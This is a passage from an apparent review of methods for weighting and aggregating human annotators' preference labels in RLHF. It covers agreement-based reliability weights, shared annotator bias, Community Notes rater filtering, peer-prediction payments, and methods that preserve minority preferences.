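| 3 | 81.2% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 0.956 | 0.956 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 87.3% | 88.1% | 94.4% | 0.970 | 0.971 | 0.988 |
| 7 | 91.0% | 93.2% | 97.0% | 0.979 | 0.986 | 0.992 |

The Dawid-Skene model beat the majority vote by 6 to 7 points. The additive weights made no difference with three votes and added only about two points with seven, because most of them had reached the cap. However many people voted, the median final weight was 2.0 both for experts, who were right 91% of the time, and for mediocre annotators, who were right 65% of the time.

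With three votes, even the adversarial annotators ended with a median weight of 1.9. The own-vote effect accounts for much of this. In this pool, an adversarial annotator with an accuracy of 0.425 agrees with an unweighted three-vote majority about 65% of the time. The adversarial annotators' median weight fell to 1.4 with five votes and 0.4 with seven, and the rule's small gain appeared only as those weights fell.

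More data would not have helped. Going over the same items up to 20 times changed the rule's accuracy by at most 0.11 points. When Beskorovainyi replaced the two adversarial annotators with mediocre ones, the rule and the majority vote differed in accuracy by less than 0.01 points.

Beskorovainyi attributes the Dawid-Skene model's lead to its full table of errors for each annotator. But in the main simulation, each annotator was equally accurate on both answers, so a single number fully described their accuracy. An uncapped log-odds weight with a good estimate of accuracy should do about as well, and Beskorovainyi recommends such a weight as the minimum. The full table mattered more in a variant where annotators missed true matches more often than they raised false alarms, and the model's lead over the majority vote grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points.

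The gains were smaller in classifiers trained on the labels. With three votes, a 7-point lead in the labels shrank to 1.7 points in the classifier, and with a simpler classifier every difference was below one point.

### A bias that most annotators share

More votes don't help when most annotators make the same mistake. Suppose five annotators judge 100 pairs. On 60 ordinary pairs, each of them is right 90% of the time. On the other 40, the shorter response is better. Two careful annotators are still right 90% of the time, but the other three pick the longer response 90% of the time. True accuracy across all 100 pairs is 90% for the careful two and 58% for the biased three.

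A majority vote gets 68% of all labels right and picks the wrong response on 78% of the 40 pairs. The developer scores each annotator by how often they agree with that vote. The biased annotators score 88% and the careful ones 67%, which gives log-odds weights of 1.98 and 0.70. With these weights, any two biased annotators outvote everyone else. The weighted vote is wrong on 97% of the 40 pairs, and overall accuracy falls to 59%.

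When the annotators are scored again, the biased ones agree with the new consensus 91% of the time and the careful ones 58%, almost exactly the reverse of their true accuracies. Further rounds change nothing because the three biased annotators already decide every label. The Dawid-Skene model would probably produce the same error.

The table compares other ways of scoring the same five people. Each score becomes a log-odds weight.

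| What the score measures | Biased three | Careful two | Consensus labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal weights) | – | – | 68% |
| Agreement with the majority vote | 88% | 67% | 59% |
| The same, leaving out the annotator's own vote | 83% | 62% | 59% |
| Self-consistency on repeated pairs | 82% | 82% | 68% |
| Accuracy on gold items | 58% | 90% | 92% |

Leaving out the annotator's own vote doesn't help, because the other votes contain the same bias. Self-consistency doesn't identify the biased annotators either, but it doesn't penalize the careful ones. The additive rule would do less damage here than the log-odds weights because it caps each weight at 2. All five people agree with the consensus more than half the time, so their weights all drift to the cap and the result stays close to a majority vote.

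Gold items can screen out biased annotators if they include pairs where the bias leads to the wrong answer. Suppose a test has 12 ordinary pairs and 8 where the bias matters, with a pass mark of 16. A careful annotator passes 96% of the time and a biased one 0.2% of the time. If all 20 pairs are ordinary, both pass 96% of the time. The people who settle the answers must also be free of the bias. So must the experts in expert monitoring, which *How Humans Help LLMs* compares with self-consistency checks for pairs that have no known answer.

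Later outcomes are another outside standard. Hao and Duan's rule scores annotators by what users go on to prefer, so a majority of annotators can't get good scores just by agreeing with each other. But users may also prefer long answers, and the rule would then reward annotators who are biased toward length.

### When agreement also measures success

A developer who judges the weights by agreement with the consensus will not notice that the labels have become less accurate. In the five-annotator example, average agreement rises from 79% to 88% if the average uses the new weights, while the accuracy of the labels falls from 68% to 59%.

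In Du's 2025 preprint on labelling with support and opposition sliders, the weights depend partly on agreement. The preprint also uses agreement as one of the measures for comparing weighting methods, so the comparison is partly circular. Du also reports a quality score of 0.87 with these weights and 0.78 with a simple average. But the score combines low hesitation, decisiveness and consistency, so it doesn't depend on whether the labels are right.

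The agreement formula overstates agreement. For k annotators, it adds up the distances between every two people's slider settings, divides by k(k − 1) and subtracts the result from 1. There are only k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so the formula as printed subtracts half the average distance and can never fall below 0.5. Du gives 80% support and 10% opposition as an example of a clear preference, and the reverse as an example of a clear rejection. Two annotators with those opposite views would have an agreement score of 0.65.

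Du reports one result that doesn't depend on agreement. A model trained on slider labels beat a baseline 69.9% of the time, compared with 62.3% for a model trained on two-way choices. But that experiment compared ways of collecting labels from different groups of five people, so it doesn't show whether the annotator weights helped. To test that, a developer would need to change only those weights, not the labels, and compare the results on gold items.

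### A model that judges its own trainers

A trained model can also join the loop. In the product-coding system that Beskorovainyi describes, a classifier that passes a quality check becomes another voter. It starts with a weight of 1 and gains or loses weight by the same rule as a person. Since it learned from past consensus labels, it will usually agree with new ones.

In the five-annotator example, most labels on the 40 difficult pairs favour the longer response, so a model could easily learn to choose it every time. Adding that model as a sixth voter with equal weight would raise the share of wrong labels on those pairs from 78% to 88%, with ties broken at random. The next version of the model would then train on even more biased labels. Scoring the model only against the other voters wouldn't reveal its bias, because it learned that bias from them.

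Beskorovainyi suggests two safeguards but tested neither. One is to cap the model's weight below the maximum for people. If three people each have a weight of 2 and split two to one, a model with a weight of 2 can force a tie by siding with the minority, but one with a lower weight can't change the result. If only two of these people vote and they disagree, however, even a very small model weight decides the label.

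The other safeguard is to have only people label some items. Because the model hasn't influenced these labels, the developer can use them to see whether the model is pulling the consensus away from human judgment. They can't reveal a bias that the model shares with most of the people.

RE-PO's guarantee assumes that the model in training is calibrated, which a developer can check with gold items. The check should cover each type of pair separately, since a model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident about long answers.

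Gold items are a weaker safeguard if a model chooses them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* reports an experiment whose gold items were pairs on which a reward model gave one response a probability above 0.9999 of being preferred. Ninety annotators each judged nine pairs, two of them gold, and earned a bonus only if they got both gold items right. Such clear pairs help catch inattention, although someone guessing at random would earn the bonus a quarter of the time. They are less useful for catching a bias that annotators share, because a reward model trained on biased labels may give its highest probabilities to the responses the bias favors.

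### Arena rankings

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Rankings based on these votes normally treat all voters alike. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated a rating for each model and an ability θ for each annotator. θ multiplies the gap between two models' ratings in the Bradley-Terry formula. They prove that, among annotators who judged the same comparisons, those with a higher θ cast votes that fit the overall ranking more closely. θ therefore measures agreement with a ranking that the annotator's own votes helped to produce. Reversing the signs of all the ratings and abilities fits the votes equally well, as in the Dawid-Skene model. Without a constraint, two of five runs from random starting points ranked the models in one order, and the other three ranked them in the opposite order. The researchers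 fixed the direction by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, assuming that most annotators are responsible.

The am-ELO paper tested its method on votes from 2023, keeping only the 42 annotators with at least 50 votes each, who cast 4,321 of the roughly 33,000 votes. On a measure of how well the ratings predict votes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, am-ELO scored 0.758 and ordinary Elo ratings scored 0.749. The difference is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of either result.

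The researchers also corrupted some annotators' votes by reversing them, randomizing them or turning them into ties. Turning votes into ties hardly affected any ranking. For the other two changes, am-ELO cut the resulting inconsistency to about 30% of its level under ordinary Elo. It also identified the corrupted annotators with an F1 score of about 0.9. But the researchers never corrupted more than half of the annotators. If most annotators' votes were reversed, the same assumption about responsible annotators would make the honest minority look corrupt.

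Arena voters also ask their own questions, which makes a low θ hard to interpret. Someone who tests models only in a language where a low-ranked model is best would cast accurate votes that contradict the ranking. If that voter's θ were negative, each of these votes would lower the rating of the model it favoured. The am-ELO researchers acknowledge that θ mainly captures consistency with other annotators, but they still propose warning or excluding annotators whose θ falls below a threshold and rewarding the rest in proportion to θ.

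### Annotators who guess the majority

Rewards for agreement can change how people vote. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the shorter of two responses, but almost everyone expects the others to prefer the longer one. Someone paid to match the consensus should choose the longer one. If everyone does this, the vote is unanimous and every annotator's weight rises, but the label is the opposite of what most annotators prefer. Leaving each person's own vote out of the consensus they are compared with doesn't prevent this, because the annotators are still trying to predict one another.

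The best evidence from a live system comes from Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original method, which predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so f_u × f_n is high when they are on the same side. A note gets a high i_n only if raters with different viewpoints find it helpful, and the system publishes notes with an i_n of at least 0.40.

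The system fits the model once, gives the notes provisional labels and calculates how often each rater matched them. It then drops everyone below 66% and fits the model again, so past agreement determines whose ratings count. This filter and another on people whose own notes had scored badly together removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) describes the rater filter as removing people who systematically diverge from the group consensus.

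Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives a later version of the score, (s − 10h)/t. Here t is the number of eligible ratings, s is how many of them matched the final label, and h is the number of notes that the person rated helpful but others strongly marked as abusive. Someone with 15 matches out of 20 scores 0.75 and passes, but rating one such abusive note helpful lowers the score to 0.25. Only ratings made before a note's label could be known are eligible, so raters can't copy the label, though they can still try to predict it.

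Wojcik and colleagues also tested the published notes on people outside the system. In a survey of Twitter users, those who saw a misleading post with notes selected by the algorithm were about 26% less likely to agree with the post than those who saw it alone. In an earlier wave, the algorithm chose more informative notes than a supermajority vote did. These comparisons are good evidence for the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the rater filter contributed.

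### When the filter fails

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, where the true helpfulness of every note was known. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings. Some raters were "bad", meaning they marked down any note they thought was helpful enough to publish.

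When fewer than 10% of raters were bad, the filter removed most of those who misbehaved often enough to matter. At about 12%, it stopped working if they behaved badly every time, and the system published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters had shifted the consensus so far that they matched it, even though they were a small minority and didn't coordinate. A minority may be enough because notes need a high score to be published, so a few low ratings can block a good note. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers simulated only one dataset for each combination of settings.

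Raters who targeted only notes with one viewpoint could suppress all the helpful notes of that kind if they made up about 20% of all raters. Other notes were unaffected. With more polarized raters, or raters who mostly rated notes from one side, the share needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes fell as low as 5%. A sudden drop in published notes from one side could signal such an attack, but the system's estimates of each note's viewpoint become less accurate while the attack is happening. Truong and colleagues therefore call for a way to establish a note's viewpoint from outside the system.

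### What happened when agreement earned privileges

In September 2022, Community Notes introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a person's rating matches a note's eventual label and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared behaviour before and after 1 October 2022.

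The share of raters on the minority side of the viewpoint scale fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the correlation between a person's ratings and how well the notes matched their estimated viewpoint fell from 0.792 to 0.525. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell, by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

These changes are consistent with people having started to guess the majority, but other events could have caused them. Twitter also began showing the notes to all its US users that October and changed owners at the end of the month. Alimohammadi and colleagues note that the platform relaxed its definition of a helpful note around the same time, and they call their comparisons of controversial and other topics descriptive. Their best evidence against a simple change in membership is that existing raters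 shifted further than new ones over the following three months.

They also model the choice that a rater faces. Each person reports

ρ × (own view) + (1 − ρ) × (expected consensus),

where ρ is lower on controversial notes. Someone who would honestly rate a note 0.2 but expects a consensus of 0.8 reports 0.44 when ρ is 0.6. The researchers prove that, if ρ is below 1, the estimated helpfulness of at least some notes settles on the wrong value however many ratings arrive. Collecting more labels therefore can't correct for conformity.

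### Weighting people by how predictable they are

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose weighting raters by how closely the Community Notes model predicts their ratings, which avoids directly penalizing disagreement. After fitting the model, they set each person's weight to 1 divided by the average squared difference between that person's ratings and the model's predictions. A rater who is typically off by 0.1 gets a weight of 100, and one who is off by 0.3 gets about 11. Someone who consistently rates from a minority viewpoint can keep a high weight, because the model takes viewpoint into account.

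On Community Notes data from July 2023 to June 2024, this lowered the mean error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The much larger fall in the median suggests that the method mostly improved predictions for raters who were already predictable. Better predictions don't show that the system chose better notes.

The weights still depend partly on the consensus, because everyone's ratings determine the estimate of a note's helpfulness. A doctor who rejects medical notes that both political sides like will have large errors that neither leniency nor viewpoint can explain, and will lose weight. The proof that these weights are the best available assumes that people report honestly. Alimohammadi and colleagues leave open whether the new rule would make people report honestly.

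### Paying for honest reports

Some payment schemes are designed to reward honest labeling even when nobody knows the right answers. Peer prediction rewards an annotator for labels that help predict a colleague's labels. In a simple version, the annotator earns 1 point for matching the colleague on a shared pair and loses 1 point if their label on one pair matches the colleague's label on a different pair. The penalty offsets the reward for matches that would happen by chance.

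Suppose the developer shows the responses in random order and the longer response is better in 60% of pairs. The table gives an annotator's average earnings per comparison.

| Annotator | Colleague | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, accuracy 0.8 | Honest, accuracy 0.8 | 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 |
| Picks at random, or always picks the first | Honest, accuracy 0.8 | 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 |
| Always picks the longer | Honest, accuracy 0.8 | 0.56 − 0.50 = 0.06 |
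| Always picks the longer | Always picks the longer | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 |

Under this payment scheme, an annotator earns the most by labeling honestly if their colleague is also honest. But two annotators who both judge by length earn almost three times as much as two honest ones, so the scheme does not correct a bias that annotators already share.

The usual guarantee of honesty also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about which answers are likely. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), which applies peer prediction to language models, calls this assumption unrealistic and the biggest barrier to practical use. The paper proves that the assumption isn't needed when the pool of participants is large and diverse. A preference project with three labels per pair doesn't have such a pool for any one item.

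The form of payment matters too. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and Xu (2025) point out that under most schemes, honesty maximizes a person's average score, which is enough only if each extra point is worth the same to that person. If a project pays a fixed bonus for scoring above a pass mark, an annotator may do better with a strategy that has a lower average but a higher chance of passing. They look for schemes in which honesty gives the best chance of exceeding any given score. They found that no existing scheme does this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are two possible answers, as in a preference label without ties.

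Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, can favour a minority that is right. Annotators give their own answer and also predict how many people will choose each one. An answer then scores

ln(actual share / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate reward for accurate predictions gives people a reason to make them carefully.

Suppose the three biased annotators choose the longer of two responses and the two careful annotators choose the shorter one, which is better. The biased annotators think nearly everyone shares their taste, so they predict that 90% will choose the longer response. The careful annotators know how common that taste is and predict 60%. The geometric mean of the predictions for the shorter response is 17.4%, but 40% chose it, so its score is ln(0.40/0.174) = 0.83. The longer response scores ln(0.60/0.765) = −0.24. The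 careful annotators therefore score higher for their answers even though they were outvoted.

This works only because the biased annotators misjudged how common their view was. If everyone had correctly predicted the 60% to 40% split, both answers would have scored zero. Prelec's guarantee that honest answers earn the highest expected score also requires a large group of people with the same starting beliefs. Annotators must also make a prediction as well as a choice on every pair.

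## When disagreement is a difference in preference, not an error

In the example of the five annotators, the shorter response was better on the difficult pairs, so the two outvoted annotators were right. In many other comparisons, neither side is wrong. Some people want a short answer and others want a full one, and a method that scores everyone against a single right answer will treat one of these groups as mistaken.

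### The argument for giving dissenters less weight

Developers who weight annotators by agreement rely on reasoning like this:

1. Each comparison has one right answer.
2. Annotators are all trying to give that answer.
3. Someone who departs from the consensus has therefore usually made a mistake.
4. So people who often depart from the consensus should count for less.

How well reliability weighting works depends on the item. If the responses disagree about the safe dose of a medicine, one of them is right and annotators are presumably trying to find it. A dissenter has probably made a mistake, unless they are a specialist or the others share a bias. But some factual questions are less settled than they look. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Malaysia's independence. The answer "1957" is right for the Federation of Malaya, and "1963" for the formation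 of Malaysia.

The reasoning behind reliability weighting fails for matters of style, because no fact makes a brief answer better than a full one for everybody. If a developer decides that its chatbot should be brief, there is a right answer, but only because the developer chose it.

Judgments of harm are the hardest case because people disagree about what counts as harmful, and some also know things that others don't. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) points out that most annotators may miss coded language that members of the targeted minority recognize. Such an item may well have a right answer, which is the one the dissenters gave.

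Annotators may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each annotator can apply their own meaning consistently. To fix this disagreement, they would need clearer instructions rather than lower weights.

Chua and colleagues tried to measure how often a prompt has more than one good answer. Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts about culture, religion and similar topics. Three people saw each prompt and marked each of three responses as acceptable or not. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority.

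That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more acceptable responses. People can also accept two responses and prefer one of them. The study does show that a forced choice doesn't record how many people would have accepted the losing response.

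### Seventy people who like brief answers and thirty who like full ones

Suppose a project has 100 annotators, all of them careful. The two responses in each pair differ only in length, and 70 annotators always prefer the shorter one, while 30 always prefer the longer one. Five annotators chosen at random judge each pair.

Individual labels favour the brief response 70% of the time. A majority vote of five already exaggerates this split, favouring the brief response on 84% of pairs, because the minority wins only when at least three of its members judge the same pair.

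The developer now scores each annotator by agreement with that vote. Someone who likes brief answers agrees 92% of the time, and someone who likes full answers agrees 35% of the time. Their log-odds weights are 2.39 and −0.63. Because the second weight is negative, when someone who likes full answers votes for the full response, the vote counts in favour of the brief one. The brief response wins every pair, even when all five annotators chose the full one.

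| Labels used for training | Share favouring the brief response | Score gap that fits them best |
|---|---|---|
| Every individual label | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority vote of five | 84% | 1.64 |
| Log-odds weights from agreement | 100% | no limit |

A reward model trained on the weighted labels therefore approaches a probability of 1 that brief answers are better. Collecting more votes per pair doesn't help. If all 100 people judged one pair and the annotator model assigned each of them an accuracy of 0.7, the estimated odds in favor of the brief response would be about 500 trillion to 1.

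The same result can occur without a negative weight. Suppose length matters in only half of the pairs and everyone agrees on the rest. The weights are then 3.13 for annotators who like brief answers and 0.73 for those who like full ones, so one annotator who likes brief answers still outvotes four who don't. The full response wins only if all five annotators prefer it, which happens on about 1 in 400 of the pairs where length matters.

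*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates 60 raters in three equal groups. One group prefers concise responses, one detailed and one technical, each with 80% to 85% consistency. No group has a majority, so when raters compare a concise response with a detailed one, the group that prefers technical responses would decide the label.

A person can be in the majority on one question and the minority on another. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes users with unusual tastes in formality, detail and communication style all at once. If 30% of people were in the minority on each of these, independently, only 2.7% would be in the minority on all three, but 66% would be in the minority on at least one.

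### Three roles for annotators

Whether the 30 deserve less weight depends on why the developer asked them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles annotators can have.

Annotators can stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every response. They should then choose what the designers would choose, and the designers are free to overrule them. For example, the OpenAI team that filtered workers by agreement in 2022 said it was aligning the model to the researchers' own preferences. It counted agreement with the researchers below 75% against an applicant.

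They can also provide evidence, which gives designers a reason to change their minds. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or about what a community believes or prefers. Expertise matters when the question is factual, but a representative sample is enough to learn a community's preferences, as in an opinion poll. Coyne allows, though, that a few people might be unusually good at judging what others think.

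Finally, annotators can have authority, meaning that their decision binds the designers because of who the annotators are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. He argues that it could have this authority only if its members were a random or representative sample of the public and the company had agreed to accept their decisions.

Coyne discusses how each role affects the way we choose and check annotators and combine their labels, but gives no formulas for weights. The table shows the weights that seem to follow from this discussion.

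| Role | Suitable weight | Does agreement with other annotators help? |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of the designers | Accuracy on items the designers have answered | Yes, if most annotators understand what the designers want |
| Evidence about facts | Log-odds weight, from gold items if possible | Yes, if errors are independent |
| Evidence about a population's preferences | The group's share of the population divided by its share of the annotators | No |
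| Authority | Equal votes on a representative panel | No |

If people who like full answers made up 30% of users but only 15% of annotators, poll weighting would give each of those annotators a weight of 2 and every other annotator a weight of 0.82. Hao and Duan's rule rewards annotators for predicting users' choices, so it suits the few who are good at judging what others think.

The same 70-30 split should therefore be treated differently in each role. If the designers want brief answers, the 30% are wrong by definition and should count for less. If the developer wants to know what people prefer, the correct answer is that 70% prefer brief responses, and weights that turn this into 100% misreport it. If the annotators have authority, the brief response wins because more people voted for it, not because the others were unreliable. The 30% lose every vote on length, though, and Coyne adds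 that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and can expect to win some of them.

Some annotator roles can't be combined. A developer that selects annotators for agreeing with its staff removes the independence that would give them authority. Providing evidence and exercising authority are easier to combine. A jury does both, and its verdict carries weight both because juries tend to find the truth and because their members are chosen at random. Unclear instructions can also mix the roles by accident. An annotator told only to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or personal judgment.

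Coyne's most serious warning is about companies that describe their annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping control of the results. This can make the public seem to share responsibility for harm the model causes, when the company has kept most of that responsibility.

Coyne recommends collecting separate labels for separate qualities. He thinks tone is mainly the designers' choice, since it is their product, and whether a model should take sides in a political controversy is a question for people with authority. In his view, offensiveness depends on community standards and factual accuracy on evidence. Collecting separate labels is sensible but expensive, and for most preference datasets annotators answer one overall question that mixes all of these qualities. Coyne also does not say how to combine the results when the qualities conflict.

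People can disagree about which role annotators should play. If harm is a matter of community standards, each group's views should count in proportion to its size. If harm is instead a fact that the people affected are best placed to know, their labels deserve extra weight. Coyne accepts that either may be true, depending on the question.

Some researchers have begun to test the authority role. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses the demographic survey in PRISM to apply sortition, the selection of representatives by lot, and compares the resulting models with ones trained on all the raters. Few public datasets have demographic information detailed enough for this.

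### Whether agreement weights fall harder on some groups

Researchers have compared how closely different groups agree with the consensus, but have rarely measured how many people from each group a filter removes. In *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) studied a dataset in which 1,481 people had judged whether texts were positive or negative. Each person's kappa with the majority label averaged 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

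The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group (standard deviation of about 0.26), but it could still affect who gets removed. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, dropping everyone with a kappa below 0.3 would remove about 32% of White annotators and 40% of Black annotators. The significance test deserves some caution because it has 2,390 reported observations for a dataset with 1,481 annotators, so it may have counted some people more than once.

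More recent work is mostly about toxic language and hate speech. *Are we chasing ghosts?* introduces a statistic that attributes polarized labels to particular groups of annotators. In four datasets, gender and race significantly affected the labels, and disagreements were larger between groups that were further apart.

Other results suggest that demographics matter less than the text. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues) found that demographic factors explained about 8% of the variation in labels of sexism in tweets. Demographics could still affect an annotator's weight, because the weight averages over many items. One-off mistakes largely cancel, while a small but consistent difference between groups remains.

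Replacing the consensus with a language model's judgment may avoid some of this. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four tasks. How often a model agreed with an annotator depended mainly on how much the humans disagreed about the item, not on the annotator's demographic group. This is mildly reassuring for methods such as RE-PO, although the study didn't compute annotator weights.

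Gold items can have the same problem as the consensus if their answers come from one group. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), people rated how offensive Reddit comments were. White participants' ratings correlated most strongly with an existing set of offensiveness scores, while Black and Asian participants' ratings correlated significantly less. A developer who used the existing scores as gold answers would therefore tend to rate White annotators as more accurate. Experts aren't always a reliable source of gold answers either. According to *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, experts often overestimate how much of a simplified text people with intellectual disabilities will understand.

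The most direct evidence on filtering comes from Fleisig and colleagues, whose datasets included known spammers. In the survey of online workers, no filter separated spammers from genuine annotators more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES-350, removing the annotators with the lowest average kappa did better than keeping everyone only when it removed fewer than 10% of annotators. The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers, and usually made the remaining labels more uniform. The researchers didn't report whether the people removed came disproportionately from any demographic group.

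### When dissent is only carelessness

Defenders of reliability weights can point out that equal weights also have a drawback. If 20 people who answer at random join the 100 annotators, the share of labels that favour brief responses falls from 70% to 67%. On a factual item that the original 100 all get right, the share of correct labels falls from 100% to 92%. A developer who treats every dissenting label as a sincere preference will train the model partly on random clicks.

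Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some annotators have no preference to preserve. A label from someone who hasn't read the responses is useless in every role Coyne describes.

This is a good reason to screen annotators for care, but not for agreement. Self-consistency on repeated pairs doesn't penalize the 30, who would all score 100%. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a preference dataset covering several countries and languages, used attention tests and written reasons instead. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, and the team removed anyone who failed two or more. During the main collection, annotators had to explain 28% of their choices. The team removed more than 350 people who failed several checks. Written reasons are weaker evidence than they appear, since people can justify choices they never made, but a sincere dissenter can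 pass both kinds of check.

Huang and colleagues describe RGPO's hidden preference as a "statistical estimator" that combines conflicting labels, not as the one correct answer. DPO needs one winner per pair, so the labels have to be summarized somehow. But whatever the hidden preference is called, RGPO still treats the 30 annotators' labels as errors and gives them less weight. If the aim is to summarize what 100 people prefer, giving 30 of them almost no influence makes the summary worse.

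### Methods that keep the split

The simplest alternative is to train the reward model on the share of votes instead of a single winner, so that it learns to predict 70% for a 70-30 split. The main drawback is that this requires many labels. With five votes per pair, an estimate of a 70% share has a typical error of 20 percentage points, and reducing the error to 10 points takes about 20 votes per pair.

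The probabilities from the Dawid-Skene model describe confidence in one hidden answer, so developers can't use them as the shares of people who prefer each answer. *Mitigating Voter Attribute Bias for Fair Opinion Aggregation* (2023) proposes Soft D&S, a version of the model that estimates these shares more accurately. In tests on synthetic and partly synthetic data, combining Soft D&S with separate estimates for each group worked well when there were many labels per item, but a weighted majority vote worked better when labels were sparse.

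Predicting the split correctly doesn't give the 30 what they want, because reinforcement learning favours the response with the higher score even when the gap is small. In theory, training with a penalty of strength β multiplies the odds of the brief response over the full one by e^(gap/β). With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds by nearly 5,000, so the chatbot would answer almost everyone briefly. To serve both groups, the developer needs more than one model, or a model that takes each user's preference into account.

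*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each group of annotators its own right answer. The model assumes that an annotator gives their group's answer with probability θ and otherwise follows a personal habit, such as always choosing the same option. It estimates the groups' answers and each annotator's θ together, so someone who often disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group can still have a high θ.

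The researchers compared NUTMEG with methods that assume each item has one true answer. They used 150 simulated annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, with five labels on each of 500 items. As the groups disagreed on more items, the single-answer methods recovered fewer of the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. Its estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes one true answer.

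Small groups need many more labels per item. For a group that made up 30% of annotators, NUTMEG reached 92% accuracy with five labels per item. For a group that made up 10%, even 15 labels weren't enough to match that. With random assignment, a group that small would contribute no labels to 59% of items with five labels and 21% of items with 15. Assigning annotators so that every group judges every item would be cheaper than buying more randomly assigned labels.

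On real data, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgments of politeness better than classifiers trained on other labels, but the two did not differ significantly on offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think that opinions on offensiveness varied mostly within the groups, for instance over whether an encouraging remark with a swear word in it is offensive. NUTMEG also requires personal information about annotators, which the developer has to store responsibly.

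Modelling each annotator separately is difficult because there is little data on each one. In *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023), each annotator had labelled about 20 examples. A model that predicted individual ratings from the text alone had an average error of 0.87. Adding annotators' identities did not reduce the error (0.88), but adding their demographics reduced it to 0.77.

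Demographic groups are a poor guide to a taste such as brevity, which may have little to do with age or race. Ivey and colleagues suggest grouping annotators by how they label instead, though they haven't tested this. It would put the 70 and the 30 in separate groups, as intended. But it would also split the five annotators from the earlier example, and the three who chose longer responses even when they were worse would have their choices treated as correct for their group. The developer can't tell from labels alone whether a group shares a preference or a bias, and would still need gold items or other outside evidence to decide which groups to trust on which questions.
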